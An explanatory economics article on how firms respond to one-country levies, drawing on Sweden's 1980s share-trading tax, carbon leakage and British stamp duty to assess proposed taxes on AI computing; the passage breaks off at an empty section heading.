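# Relocation in response to one-country levies: securities trading, carbon emissions and AI training

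## What can happen when only one country taxes an activity?

A unilateral levy is a tax that one country puts on an activity while other countries tax it more lightly or not at all. The activity may then shrink, change form or move abroad. Economists have studied two cases in detail, with seemingly opposite results. Sweden taxed share trading from 1984 to 1991, and much of the trading in Swedish shares moved to London. Many governments charge factories and power stations for the carbon dioxide they emit, and most studies find that few of those emissions have moved elsewhere. Legislators and economists have since begun to propose taxes on the computing that artificial intelligence (AI) companies use, which raises the question of whether that computing would move abroad.

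The effect of a one-country levy depends largely on the levy base, meaning what is taxed. Sweden's levy applied to brokers' services. Carbon charges apply to each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, and a government can impose them in two ways. A carbon tax fixes the price per tonne but not the total emitted. Under an emissions trading system, the government caps total emissions, issues allowances up to the cap and requires each covered plant to surrender one allowance per tonne. Plants buy and sell allowances, and this trading sets the price.

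One possible tax base for AI is compute, the processing power that companies use to develop and run models, which engineers count in operations or chip-hours. Training builds a model by passing large amounts of data through the chips. Inference runs the finished model each time a user submits a query. A compute levy could fall on chips, electricity, chip-hours or a data centre's receipts. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the choice matters because companies change whatever the tax authority measures.

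### What a taxed firm can do

A firm that faces a new levy of €1 million a year at its present scale can respond in four ways. It can pay the levy, either out of profit or by raising its prices. It can do less of the taxed activity. It can stay in the country and switch to something untaxed that serves nearly the same purpose. Or it can carry on the same activity in another country.

Campbell and Froot (1994), in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*, found that Sweden's tax tended to push share trading abroad, while bond traders switched to untaxed instruments at home. Faivre and Cen expect a similar mix of responses for AI. A developer facing an electricity tax might design its models to give shorter answers, replace parts of its system with algorithms that need less computing, or charge customers more. Higher prices also reduce the activity somewhat, because some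 customers buy less.

A fifth response is for the firm to book its income elsewhere without changing the activity itself. A company might keep its engineers and factories where they are, transfer its patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay that subsidiary royalties. Tax officials call this profit shifting. *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* (2022), a working paper from the EU Tax Observatory, estimates that paper profits respond about three times as strongly to tax as the tax base as a whole does. This is roughly what one would expect, since moving a contract is easier than moving a workforce.

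Booking income abroad can even lead a company to keep its real activity at home. Devereux, Auerbach, Keen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Reform Options*, note that a business able to shift its profit has less reason to shift its operations, and that the reverse also holds. Companies could once place patents and similar assets in a low-tax country without running a full business there. Newer international rules require the staff who control the assets to be there too, so a company that wants the low rate now has to move people. A firm has much less room to relabel carbon emissions or chip-hours than profit or receipts, because emissions come from a particular chimney and chip-hours are used on a particular machine, while profit and receipts are entries in accounts.

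### When moving pays

A firm gains by moving when the levy it saves over its planning period exceeds the extra cost of running abroad over that period plus the one-off cost of the move. If T is the levy saved each year, E the extra annual running cost abroad, M the one-off cost and n the number of years, the firm moves when

n × T > (n × E) + M

*Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) applies the same test to rich individuals. An investor emigrates when the present value of future wealth-tax bills, which counts later sums for less than immediate ones, exceeds the personal cost of leaving. The simple version above does not discount later sums. Since the firm pays M at the start and collects its savings over years, that version slightly overstates the case for moving.

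Suppose the firm is a small trading desk that owes a levy of €1 million a year. Moving abroad would cost €500,000, and an office there would cost €200,000 a year more to run. Over five years, the firm would save €5 million in levies and spend €1.5 million. It therefore leaves, and it recovers the cost of moving in under eight months.

Suppose the firm is a cement works that pays the same levy of €1 million a year, and its owners plan over 20 years. If they moved production abroad, a replacement plant would cost €60 million and shipping cement back to their customers would add €400,000 a year. Over the 20 years, they would save €20 million in levies and spend €68 million, so they stay. The levy would have to exceed €3.4 million a year before moving saved them money.

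When the old cement plant wears out, though, the owners must build a new one somewhere, and the one-off cost of moving falls to the difference between building abroad and building at home. If that difference is €2 million, going abroad costs €10 million over 20 years and still saves €20 million, so they build the new plant abroad. An existing plant that stays put is therefore weak evidence that a levy has no effect on location. Devereux and colleagues make the related point that a government can, in principle, tax the income from sunk investments without driving the business away.

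A firm is also less likely to move if it can avoid the levy cheaply at home. T is the least the levy would cost the firm if it stayed, including the cost of any steps to avoid it. If the trading desk can avoid the whole levy by switching to an untaxed instrument at a cost of €50,000 a year, moving would save it only that amount, which is too little to justify the move.

A firm's decision to relocate can also depend on what its competitors do. *Relocation in presence of polluting and heterogeneous technologies* (Ing and Nicolaï, 2020) models two competing firms, one clean and one dirty, that decide at the same time whether to leave a high-tax region for a low-tax one. Both leave when moving is cheap, and both stay when it is very expensive. At costs in between, only one leaves. It can be either firm, because the dirty firm saves more tax per unit but the clean firm makes more units.

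### How much leaks abroad

The leakage rate, L, is the increase in the activity abroad that a levy causes, divided by the reduction at home. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines it this way for carbon dioxide, and the same ratio works for share trades or chip-hours. The effect on the world as a whole follows from it:

net global reduction = home reduction × (1 − L)

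Suppose a carbon levy cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes. If L is 5 per cent, emissions abroad rise by 5 tonnes and global emissions fall by 95 tonnes. If L is 50 per cent, the net reduction is 50 tonnes. If L is 120 per cent, emissions abroad rise by 120 tonnes, and the levy adds 20 tonnes to global emissions.

L can exceed 100 per cent even though foreign producers have little reason to add more output than home producers give up, because foreign plants may emit more per unit. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, give an example in which foreign producers start with a fifth of the market. For every 100 units that home producers give up, foreign producers add 67, and buyers do without the other 33 because the price has risen. If both sets of plants emit the same amount per unit, L is 67 per cent. If the foreign plants emit twice as much, roughly the gap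 between coal-fired and gas-fired electricity, L is 133 per cent.

The result also depends on what firms at home can do besides producing less. When Perino and colleagues let home producers clean up their plants in response to a carbon price, L in the dirty-foreigner example falls from 133 to 60 per cent, because much of the home reduction no longer comes from cutting output that foreign producers would replace. Their model covers countries inside a shared carbon-pricing system, but the arithmetic is the same for leakage to countries outside one.

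If countries share an emissions trading system with a fixed cap and one of them adds its own levy, its plants need fewer allowances. Plants in the other countries use the spare allowances, so total emissions stay at the cap whatever the value of L.

Forecasts of carbon leakage have occasionally exceeded 100 per cent. One model cited in the IPCC report gave rates from 25 to 130 per cent, depending on its assumptions, though the report adds that other studies make the upper end look unlikely. Measured rates are much lower. *Addressing Carbon Leakage*, a guide from the policy institute IISD, cites averages of 13 and 25 per cent.

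L can be misleading when firms respond in ways other than moving. If traders switch to an untaxed instrument at home, the taxed activity falls and nothing appears abroad, so L is zero even if the new instrument does as much harm. If a company books its profit in another country and changes nothing else, there is no reduction at home to measure, but the home country still loses the revenue.

### Where the levy attaches

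Whether moving helps a firm depends on which link to the country makes it liable for the tax. The ANU Tax and Transfer Policy Institute's *Principles of International Tax* (2021) illustrates the possible links with an American company that makes widgets in China and sells them to Australians. China is the source country, the United States the country of residence and Australia the destination.

A source-based levy applies where the activity takes place. For example, if China taxed the widget factory's emissions, the company could avoid the tax by making widgets in another country.

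A residence-based levy applies to a country's own firms or people wherever they act. An American tax on a company's worldwide profit would still apply if the company moved its operations from China to Vietnam. The company could escape the tax only by ceasing to be American. Wealth taxes usually work this way, and some taxpayers do leave. Norway raised its wealth tax rate from 0.85 to 1.1 per cent in 2022, and *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* reports that 82 wealthy people, with about 46 billion kroner between them, left in 2022 and 2023, more than in the previous 13 years combined. Norway also raised its tax on dividends and tightened its exit tax at about the same time, so the departures cannot all be attributed to the wealth tax. The United States makes escape harder by taxing its citizens even when they live abroad.

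A destination-based levy applies where the buyer is. Australia's goods and services tax, for example, covers a widget bought by an Australian consumer, no matter who made it or where. The manufacturer can't avoid the tax by moving its factory, and its customers are unlikely to move. The IMF's *Corporate Taxation in the Global Economy* (2019) explains that taxing by destination limits tax competition between countries because final consumers are relatively immobile.

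Leakage can be negative under a carbon tax on consumption. Perino and colleagues calculate a leakage rate, L, of minus 25 per cent for such a tax if foreign producers supply a fifth of the market and their plants are as clean as domestic ones. Buyers cut back on imports as well as home products, so emissions fall by 25 tonnes abroad for every 100 tonnes they fall at home.

### When departure defeats the purpose

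Suppose a levy reduces an activity at home from 100 units to 40, and 54 of the 60 lost units move abroad, so L is 90 per cent. Whether the levy has worked depends on what the government wanted it to achieve.

If the activity caused a local nuisance, such as noise or a strained water supply, the levy has removed 60 per cent of the problem. The neighbours benefit equally whether the missing activity moved or stopped, although people near the new sites may now face a similar nuisance.

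If the harm is worldwide, only the 6 units that disappeared altogether reduce it. A tonne of carbon dioxide, for example, does the same damage wherever it is emitted. A region can therefore welcome a factory's departure or arrival when a group of regions acting together would not. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (2026) includes this difference in a model of mobile industry, in which the value of a move depends on whether the aim is regional or collective.

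If the government wanted revenue, it can tax only the 40 units that remain. It loses the same revenue whether a firm closes or moves abroad. Some supporters of taxes on securities trading want revenue and others want less trading. Campbell and Froot warn that a tax that sends trades offshore or into untaxed assets will disappoint both groups.

A levy on AI computing could serve any of these purposes. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP told Ohio households to expect a $27 rise in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. If a levy on data-centre electricity led a company to build its next data centre abroad, those households would be better off. But if legislators passed the levy because they feared that companies were developing the most powerful models too fast, and the company then trained the same model abroad, the levy would not have reduced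 the danger.

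## Why did trading in Swedish shares move to London?

From 1 January 1984, Sweden charged 0.5 per cent on each purchase and each sale of shares made through a registered Swedish broker. The tax on a round trip (buying shares and later selling them) was therefore 1 per cent. Parliament doubled this to 2 per cent from 1 July 1986. In January 1989 it extended the tax, at much lower rates, to bonds and bills (government debt due within about a year). It abolished the tax on bonds and bills in April 1990, halved the share tax in January 1991 and ended it on 1 December 1991.

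The tax was a response to high pay in finance more than to problems in the markets. Campbell and Froot report that its supporters in the labour movement objected to how much bright young people earned for work that seemed unproductive, not to share trading itself. Barr and Sellin, two economists at Sweden's central bank, add in *Throwing sand in the gears* that the government needed money to reduce its deficit. They found that the usual economic argument for such a tax, that it calms prices by discouraging speculation, played little part in the public debate.

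Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, argues that these political motives make Sweden close to a natural experiment. If the government did not adopt the tax in response to the market, later changes in the market are easier to attribute to the tax. However, Lundgren recalls in *Omsättningsskatten på aktier*, a January 1990 parliamentary motion for repeal, that the government's bills also cited the steep rise in Stockholm share prices, which weakens this argument somewhat.

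### Avoiding the tax with a foreign broker

Suppose an American pension fund sold SEK 10 million of shares in the telecoms company Ericsson in late 1986 and bought them back a month later at the same price. With a Stockholm broker, it would have owed SEK 100,000 in tax on each trade. With a London broker, it would have owed no tax and ended up with the same shares. Campbell and Froot point out that a foreign broker is a nearly perfect substitute for a Swedish one, even though a share in Volvo has no perfect substitute.

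The fund had no plant to rebuild and nothing to ship, so its one-off cost of moving was close to zero. Moving would also save it a good deal of money. Lundgren estimated that trading in Stockholm, with the tax, cost three times as much as trading in London or New York.

Swedish investors had fewer ways to avoid the tax. They could trade privately without a broker, but Barr and Sellin note that such trades became taxable once they passed SEK 500,000 in a year. Swedes could use a foreign broker only if they set up a home or a company abroad. Campbell and Froot report that Sweden then taxed the money they moved abroad at three times the round-trip rate, which comes to 6 per cent at the rates in force after July 1986.

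That charge deterred most investors from moving. A Swede who sold and replaced an entire portfolio every year would save 2 per cent a year by moving and recover the 6 per cent charge in three years. Few investors traded that much. Swan and Westerholm, in *The Impact of Transaction Costs on Turnover and Asset Prices*, put turnover in Stockholm at 18 per cent of the market's value just before the first tax cut. An investor trading at that rate would save 0.36 per cent a year and need almost 17 years to break even, without counting the cost of the offshore company. Exchange controls were also an obstacle until Sweden removed the last of them in 1989.

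### How much trading moved

There are two sets of figures on the move. Lundgren's come from Aktiefrämjandet, an association that was campaigning against the tax, and cover all Swedish shares from 1986 to 1989. Campbell and Froot's come from the central bank, begin in 1988 and cover only large companies, comparing trading in Stockholm with trading in London and New York. On average, Stockholm had 61 per cent of the trading in these companies in 1988, 52 per cent in 1991 and 56 per cent in 1992, the first year without the tax. The table gives both sets as the share of trading that took place abroad.

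| Year | Stockholm turnover, SEK billion (Lundgren) | Foreign turnover, SEK billion (Lundgren) | Abroad, all shares (from Lundgren) | Abroad, large companies (from Campbell and Froot) | Abroad, large companies' unrestricted shares (from Campbell and Froot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 141 | 20 | 12% | – | – |
| 1987 | 125 | 30 | 19% | – | – |
| 1988 | 116 | 50 | 30% | 39% | 53% |
| 1989 | 108 | 75 | 41% | 43% | 58% |
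| 1990 | – | – | – | 44% | 58% |
| 1991 | – | – | – | 48% | 60% |
| 1992 | – | – | – | 44% | 50% |

The foreign turnover figures are rough. In *med anledning av prop. 1988/89:150 med förslag till slutlig reglering av statsbudgeten*, eight months before Lundgren's motion, Wachtmeister and Lundgren (1989) put the share of turnover abroad in 1988 at about 40 per cent, while the later figures put it at 30 per cent. Still, both series show a large and growing foreign share while the tax was at its highest.

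The last column covers only unrestricted shares, the ones foreigners could buy. Only Swedes could own restricted shares, and foreigners held a disproportionate part of the unrestricted ones. In 1988 Stockholm had only 47 per cent of the trading in unrestricted shares, against 61 per cent for all the large companies' shares. After repeal, the first figure rose by ten percentage points in a year and the second by four. Campbell and Froot conclude that foreigners tended to respond to the tax by trading elsewhere, and Swedes by trading less.

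They also followed one group of foreigners directly, using records of more than two million trades by large American institutions. In 1987 these institutions paid an average of 136 basis points in tax per round trip in Swedish shares, when the statutory rate was 200. By 1990 they paid an average of 26, although the rate had not changed. If each trade was either taxed in full or not at all, the untaxed proportion of their trading grew from about a third to almost nine-tenths. Their brokers had learned to trade Swedish shares in London or New York, or to trade in Sweden without a Swedish broker.

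The same institutions traded Swedish shares about as heavily as before, relative to their trading in other countries' shares, so the leakage rate for them was close to 100 per cent.

Trading in smaller companies mostly stopped rather than moving to London, presumably because few foreigners had ever dealt in such shares. Barr and Sellin found that small and medium-sized companies lost the most liquidity, meaning the ease with which an owner can find a buyer. Björk, in *Avskaffande av omsättningsskatten på värdepapper*, another repeal motion from January 1990, reports that trading had practically ceased in nearly 200 of the roughly 300 companies on the Stockholm exchange.

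Adjusted for share prices, Lundgren's figures imply a leakage rate of roughly 30 per cent for the whole market between 1986 and 1989. At 1986 prices, Stockholm's annual turnover fell by SEK 79 billion, from 141 billion to about 62 billion, while foreign turnover rose by 23 billion, from 20 billion to about 43 billion. The adjustment is needed because Björk's measure of the market's growth rose from 725 to 1,262 over those years, so a krona of turnover in 1989 bought far fewer shares. Without the adjustment, Stockholm lost 33 billion and foreign markets gained 55 billion, which would put the rate at 167 per cent.

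Even that may be too high, because most London trading went through dealers, who buy from one investor, sell to another and trade among themselves in between. In *Finansiella marknader*, Bergström, Hörngren and colleagues (1991) point out that such dealing raises recorded turnover above what investors themselves buy and sell. The October 1987 crash also fell within the period, so some of the missing trades might have disappeared even without the tax. The estimate is crude, but it suggests that much more of Stockholm's lost trading stopped than moved.

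### Did 60 per cent leave in 1986?

Accounts of the Swedish tax often give more dramatic numbers. *Financial Transactions Taxes*, a Canadian research paper, is typical. It reports that the 1986 announcement that the tax would double drove 60 per cent of trading in the 11 most active Swedish share classes to London. Those classes made up half of all trading in Swedish shares, so 30 per cent of the total would have left. The paper also reports that more than half of all Swedish trading had gone by 1990.

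Its footnotes cite the same two pages of Umlauf for both claims. Swan and Westerholm also rely on him for a figure of about 50 per cent by 1990. Umlauf studied share returns between 1980 and 1987, so the 1990 figure falls outside the period he analysed. In his abstract, he writes more vaguely that "large proportions" of trading moved to London when the rate rose.

An immediate loss of 30 per cent does not fit the other evidence. In Lundgren's figures, foreign markets had 12 per cent of the trading in 1986. Even if all of this foreign trading took place after the July increase, along with half of Stockholm's trading for the year, foreign markets would have had only 22 per cent in the second half. The American institutions, which were freer to leave than almost anyone, paid two-thirds of the statutory tax in 1987. A 1986/87 motion in Riksdagen, Sweden's parliament, put foreigners' share of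 both ownership and trading in Stockholm at only 10 to 15 per cent.

Foreign markets reached 30 per cent of all trading in 1988, two years after the increase. The 60 per cent figure is therefore believable for where trading in the most active shares ended up, but not for how quickly it moved.

The claim about 1990 depends on which shares are counted and how they are weighted. Campbell and Froot found that an average of 44 per cent of trading in large Swedish companies took place abroad that year, including in New York. This simple average gives every company the same weight. In 1988, Stockholm had 97 per cent of the trading in the medical company Gambro but 27 per cent in Ericsson, the most heavily traded Swedish company. Weighting the average by turnover would raise the foreign share, quite possibly to more than half. For unrestricted shares, even the simple average was 58 per cent abroad.

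"More than half" looks too high for all Swedish shares. Lundgren's figure for 1989 was 41 per cent, and Campbell and Froot's averages barely changed between 1989 and 1990. In his motion, Lundgren also repeats the Stockholm exchange board's claim that 80 per cent of Swedish share trading took place abroad, but his own table contradicts it. The 80 per cent is close to the figure for Ericsson alone, 77 per cent in 1989.

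### How much of the move did the tax cause?

London was attracting business from all over Europe in these years. In October 1986, three months after Sweden doubled its tax, the Big Bang reforms cut the cost of trading on the London exchange. Lundgren conceded that the exodus was also due to foreign competitors becoming tougher and more skilful, but he thought the tax was the dominant and probably the decisive reason.

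Trading in other countries' shares gives some idea of how much trading in Swedish shares London would have attracted without the tax. *Financial Transactions Taxes* reports that London had about a third of the trading in French and German companies around this time. Its share of trading in Swiss companies rose from 16 per cent in 1991 to 22 per cent in 1993. France, Switzerland and, until 1991, Germany also had transaction taxes, so none of these is an untaxed comparison, but their rates were a fraction of Sweden's. Canada had no such tax, but 45 per cent of the trading by value in shares listed in both Canada and the United States took place outside Canada in 1995 for Canadian companies. That figure probably overstates what Sweden would have lost without a tax, because these companies had sought American investors and Canada is next to the largest share market in the world.

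If a third is a fair guess at London's share of trading in a large Swedish company without the tax, the tax could explain about 15 of the 48 percentage points traded abroad in 1991. The effect of repeal suggests a smaller figure, since only four percentage points of trading returned to Stockholm in 1992, or ten for unrestricted shares. Another reform could have caused this return, but the most obvious candidate, the end of limits on foreign ownership, came too late, on 1 January 1993 (Jonung 2002, *Vem ska äga Sverige*).

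The amount of trading that came back within a year is a poor measure of the tax's effect, though, because share trading moves slowly in either direction. Dealers earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. Bergström and colleagues explain that dealers need a wider gap when orders come less often, since they earn less and hold unsold shares for longer. Each investor who left Stockholm therefore made trading there slightly more expensive for those who remained, on top of the tax. Sweden made this worse by extending the share tax to dealers' own trades at half the normal rate, in 1987 according to Campbell and Froot and in 1989 according to Barr and Sellin. Once the orders had moved to London, the gap was narrower there, and repealing the tax did not remove that advantage. Bergström and colleagues warned in 1991, before the final repeal, that trading slowed by a tax can be hard to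 restart.

Trading moved abroad gradually, which fits this account. The American institutions faced the same 2 per cent tax from 1987 to 1990 and avoided more of it each year. Campbell and Froot suggest that brokers needed time to build up staff and expertise abroad. The removal of exchange controls in 1989 also contributed to the move, which Barr and Sellin found became especially clear afterwards.

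Bergström and colleagues report that the elasticity of trading in Stockholm with respect to its total cost was about −1 between 1970 and 1988, so doubling the cost of a trade would halve the amount of trading. The full effect takes at least a year to appear. The underlying study put costs other than the tax at 0.9 per cent, so the 1986 tax increase raised the total from 1.9 to 2.9 per cent. With an elasticity of −1, Stockholm should have lost about 34 per cent of its trading, but at constant share prices it lost about 56 per cent between 1986 and 1989.

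On this evidence, the tax explains much of Stockholm's decline, and the crash, London's reforms and the end of exchange controls explain a good part of it too. The elasticity doesn't show how much trading moved to London, because it measures the fall in Stockholm without separating trades that moved from trades that never happened. Campbell and Froot add that the response should be larger where investors have alternatives, and they would trust such estimates only for rough calculations.

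Swan and Westerholm found that Stockholm's turnover rose after repeal, from 18 per cent of the market's value to 22 per cent after the first cut in the tax and 30 per cent after the second. The full rise took 14.5 months, so the 1992 figures for Stockholm's share of trading don't show the full recovery. A reasonable reading is that London would have taken a large part of the trading in Sweden's biggest companies anyway, and that the tax brought the move forward and made it perhaps 10 or 15 percentage points larger.

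### Prices, volatility and revenue

Share prices fell when investors learned of the tax. The Stockholm index dropped by 2.2 per cent on 24 October 1983, the day the tax was first announced, and by 0.8 per cent on the day in March 1986 when the government announced the increase. News of the first tax had probably leaked, since prices had already fallen by 5.35 per cent in the 30 days before its announcement. *Financial Transactions Taxes* describes these falls as about equal to the present value of the tax that future owners could expect to pay.

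Swan and Westerholm estimate much larger gains in share prices from repeal, 7.5 per cent from the first cut and 9.7 per cent from the second. But they compare prices over more than a year, and many other things move prices in that time. The reaction on the day of an announcement is better evidence because other events affect it less, though it excludes any effect investors had already expected.

Prices did not become steadier. Umlauf found no fall in volatility after the tax was introduced or after it was increased. Bergström and colleagues found no measurable effect in 19 years of data, however they specified their model, and Barr and Sellin found none with a different statistical method. We would expect roughly this if the tax discouraged traders who steady prices as well as those who unsettle them. So Sweden gained little except revenue in return for the lost trading.

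The tax also raised less than expected. Björk put receipts at about SEK 2.2 billion on 1989 turnover, while the government's budget had assumed 4.7 billion for the financial year. He and Lundgren argued that the state was losing SEK 800 or 900 million a year overall, because fewer share sales meant less capital gains tax. But both were campaigning for repeal, and Lundgren attributed to the tax the whole decline since the first half of 1986, before the higher rate and the crash.

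The claim that the tax rate was too high to serve its purpose has better support. Bergström and colleagues calculated that halving the tax would raise turnover by 65 to 85 per cent, partly through higher share prices. The government would lose only 10 to 15 per cent of its receipts from the tax, and would more than recover the loss through other taxes on shareholders.

### Why bond traders stayed in Sweden

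The tax on bonds and bills grew out of a scandal over trading losses. In early 1987, the city of Stockholm announced that it had lost SEK 450 million on interest-rate futures and options, and the insurer Folksam lost SEK 300 million. Stig Malm, who chaired both Folksam and the Swedish Trade Union Council, attacked the money markets for destabilising the economy and widening pay gaps. That September he proposed taxing them. The government said it agreed because it wanted to treat bonds and shares alike.

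The tax rates on bonds and bills were far lower than the rate on shares. The tax on buying and then selling a bond with more than five years to run was 3 basis points, or SEK 30,000 on a SEK 100 million holding. For a bill with less than 90 days to run, it was a fifth of one basis point. Yet Campbell and Froot report that in the first week of the tax, bond trading was about 85 per cent below its average for the summer of 1987, before the government had proposed the tax. Trading in futures on bonds and bills fell by about 98 per cent, and options trading nearly stopped. Trading in bills, which were taxed at the lowest rates, fell by only about 20 per cent.

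Much of the fall in futures trading came before the tax took effect. A trader who expects trading in a market to collapse has reason to leave early, to avoid holding a contract that nobody will buy. Barr and Sellin found that turnover in the money market fell from about SEK 1,750 billion in 1988 to SEK 532 billion in 1989, and that one of Sweden's two options exchanges had to close.

Traders could easily switch to untaxed instruments. A futures contract, for instance, fixes the interest rate or price for a later transaction, on terms set by an exchange. Two banks can make nearly the same deal privately through a forward-rate agreement, which the Swedish tax did not cover. By mid-1989 the forward market had even adopted the expiry dates of the old futures contracts. Longer-term traders used swaps, in which two parties exchange streams of interest payments. Investors who wanted to hold debt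 bought debentures, a type of bond that the tax did not cover, or variable-rate notes, which they could trade without a broker.

Little bond trading seems to have moved abroad. According to one motion in the Riksdag, a large part of it had gone to Copenhagen, but Campbell and Froot found little sign of migration. Foreigners could have traded krona bonds anywhere, but they were less active in this market than in shares, and Swedish banks could avoid the tax more cheaply at home. Share traders had no untaxed contract to switch to, because the law also taxed options and futures on shares. Their cheapest way to avoid the tax was to use a foreign broker. Campbell and Froot suspect that some bond trading would also have left if the tax had lasted longer.

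The result was worse for the finance ministry than with shares. It had forecast SEK 1,500 million a year from bonds and bills, but collected about 50 million a year on average and 80 million in its best year. The tax base had almost disappeared, even though the leakage rate was close to zero. Trading in bonds, bills and futures on them picked up again after the tax ended in April 1990.

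## Why has British stamp duty survived?

Britain had its own tax on share trading when London brokers took business from Stockholm. The brokers could still offer untaxed trading in Ericsson because British stamp duty applies to shares in British companies and, with a few exceptions, not to foreign shares traded in London. The duty has outlasted the Swedish tax by 35 years and raised about £4.3 billion in 2024–25.

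Stamp duty is two taxes, both paid only by the buyer at 0.5 per cent of the price. The older one essentially dates from 1694, according to ShareSoc's *Modernisation of the Stamp Taxes on Shares Framework*, a briefing for individual investors. Under it, a sale of shares took legal effect only once the transfer document carried an official stamp. In 1986 the government added stamp duty reserve tax to catch purchases for which no document was ever stamped. Some investors, for instance, bought and resold shares within the stock exchange's two-week accounting period and so never registered as owners.

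Campbell and Froot describe the British tax as a tax on registration, the legal transfer of a share from one owner to another. It follows the issuance principle of taxing share trades according to where the issuing company is based, not where the trade happens.

### The same trade under both sets of rules

Suppose an American pension fund buys £1 million of shares in a British company and sells them a year later at the same price. It owes £5,000 on the purchase and nothing on the sale, when the next buyer pays. Using a New York broker wouldn't avoid the £5,000, because the fund still needs the company to recognise it as the new owner. Mayer Brown's *The New UK Securities Transfer Tax* (2026) explains that a company generally cannot register a transfer until the tax authority, HMRC, has confirmed that the buyer has paid or is exempt.

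Under the Swedish rules of 1986 to 1990, the fund would have owed £10,000 on the purchase and £10,000 on the sale if it used a Swedish broker, and nothing if it used a London one. But a buyer can become the legal owner of a British share only through a transfer that British law recognises, and no foreign firm offers a substitute for such a transfer.

The British tax is also easy to collect. Almost all share dealing on the market passes through CREST, the electronic system that exchanges shares for payment, and ShareSoc notes that CREST collects the tax automatically. HMRC therefore rarely needs to pursue overseas buyers. Campbell and Froot reported one exception in 1994. For practical reasons, officials did not try to collect the reserve tax on trades between two foreign investors.

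Even so, the large American institutions that had learned to avoid almost nine-tenths of the Swedish tax by 1990 paid close to the full 50 basis points per round trip in British shares. This is good evidence that they could not avoid the British tax by changing broker. They may still have had other ways to avoid it, because the records left out the main alternatives, depositary receipts and derivatives.

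### A low rate and a failed computer project

The British tax was also much lower than the Swedish one. Britain charged 2 per cent from 1974, cut the rate to 1 per cent in April 1984 and halved it again in October 1986, three months after Sweden doubled its tax. From then until the end of 1990, buying and then selling a share incurred four times as much tax in Stockholm as in London. Investors have less to gain from avoiding a lower tax, so the design of the British tax can't fully explain its survival.

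But a low rate alone would not have been enough. Swedish bond traders abandoned the taxed instruments over a charge of 3 basis points or less, because they had close untaxed substitutes. Campbell and Froot suspect that British governments cut the rate partly because investors were finding more ways around the duty.

Luck played a part too. In its 1990 Budget, the government announced that it would abolish stamp duty once the London Stock Exchange had introduced Taurus, an electronic settlement system. The project collapsed in spring 1993, and the tax stayed.

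### Revenue and rules today

Stamp duty on shares raised £830 million in 1992–93. Trading in British shares on the London exchange came to £216.9 billion in 1992. A 0.5 per cent tax without exemptions would have raised £1,085 million on that trading, so the government collected roughly three-quarters of that amount.

Receipts are now about five times as large as in 1992. Property Industry Eye's *Sharp rise in stamp duty receipts* reports that all stamp taxes raised £18.2 billion in 2024–25, of which £13.9 billion came from land and buildings. The other £4.3 billion came from shares and similar securities, the only other category in HMRC's *UK Stamp Tax Statistics*. For 2025–26, Mortgage Solutions' *Stamp duty bill rises 9% as IHT receipts reach record high* (2026) gives a total of £20 billion, including a small tax on homes owned through companies. The Intermediary's *Stamp duty receipts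 reach £15.2bn as lower thresholds drive higher tax bills* (2026) puts the land tax at £15.2 billion, so shares and the small housing tax together raised about £4.8 billion. Inflation and higher share prices explain part of the growth since 1992, so these totals can't rule out that a larger fraction of trading now escapes the tax, but they do show that the tax base has not collapsed.

The government plans to merge the two taxes into a single securities transfer tax by late 2027, as Investment Week's *Stamp Duty on shares to be replaced by Securities Transfer Tax* (2026) reported after the October Budget. HMRC's *Modernisation of stamp taxes on shares Draft Legislation* keeps the 0.5 per cent rate and applies the tax wherever the trade takes place and wherever the buyer and seller live. Liability depends on where the company is incorporated. Mayer Brown note that shares in a company incorporated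 abroad will generally be outside the tax, even if the company is tax-resident in Britain or keeps its share register there.

Ordinary bonds remain untaxed. HMRC's *Clause 1* (2026), the official notes on the draft, lists more than 30 exemptions, including transfers to charities, transfers within a group of companies, stock loans, and shares that trade only on recognised markets for growing companies. Intermediaries, the dealers who buy shares to sell them on, are also exempt. This avoids the extra dealing costs that Sweden caused by taxing dealers, but HMRC has to decide who counts as an intermediary.

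### The ways out that remain

An investor who wants exposure to a British company without owning its shares can buy a depositary receipt. A bank holds the shares and issues tradable claims on them. When the claims change hands, the bank remains the legal owner of the shares, so there is no new owner to register and no stamp duty to pay. American depositary receipts, which trade in the United States and London, are the best-known kind.

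To discourage investors from using depositary receipts to avoid the duty, Britain charges 1.5 per cent, three times the normal rate, when someone transfers existing shares into a receipt scheme. On £1 million of shares, that is £15,000, compared with the £5,000 an ordinary buyer would pay each time the shares changed hands. The receipts therefore save tax only if the shares would otherwise have changed hands more than three times, which is likely if many short-term traders pass them around but unlikely if a fund holds them for years.

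The charge limits the use of receipts but does not end it. According to Campbell and Froot, receipts accounted for £24.3 billion, or 16 per cent, of the £149.9 billion traded in British shares and receipts in London and the United States in the second half of 1992. More than half of the trading in receipts took place in the United States.

HMRC's *Stamp Taxes on Shares* (2023) removed the entry charge for newly issued shares that go straight into a depositary scheme, and for transfers that form part of raising capital. A company can therefore create untaxed receipts when it raises money, and Mayer Brown expect later trades within the scheme to stay untaxed under the new law. The same rules apply to clearance services, which hold legal title to shares while their customers trade them by book entry. The entry charge does not apply if a clearance service chooses to have its customers pay 0.5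 per cent on each trade.

Investors can also avoid the duty by using derivatives. Under a contract for difference, a bank pays the investor if a share's price rises and the investor pays the bank if it falls. The investor gets the gain or loss without buying the share, so owes no stamp duty. The bank may buy the share to protect itself, but if it qualifies as an intermediary, that purchase is exempt.

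Such contracts suit large investors better than small ones because much of the cost of arranging a private contract is fixed, as the economist René Stulz points out in a comment published with Campbell and Froot's chapter. If setting one up costs £2,000, an investor with £1 million avoids £5,000 in tax and saves £3,000 overall, while an investor with £100,000 would spend £2,000 to avoid £500.

It is hard to tell how much derivatives trading the tax has caused. In 1992, trading in futures on the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, rose by 52 per cent, and trading in options on the index rose by 37 per cent. But trading in options on individual British shares fell by 4 per cent that year, and the tax rate had not changed since 1986.

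### How much trading does the tax prevent?

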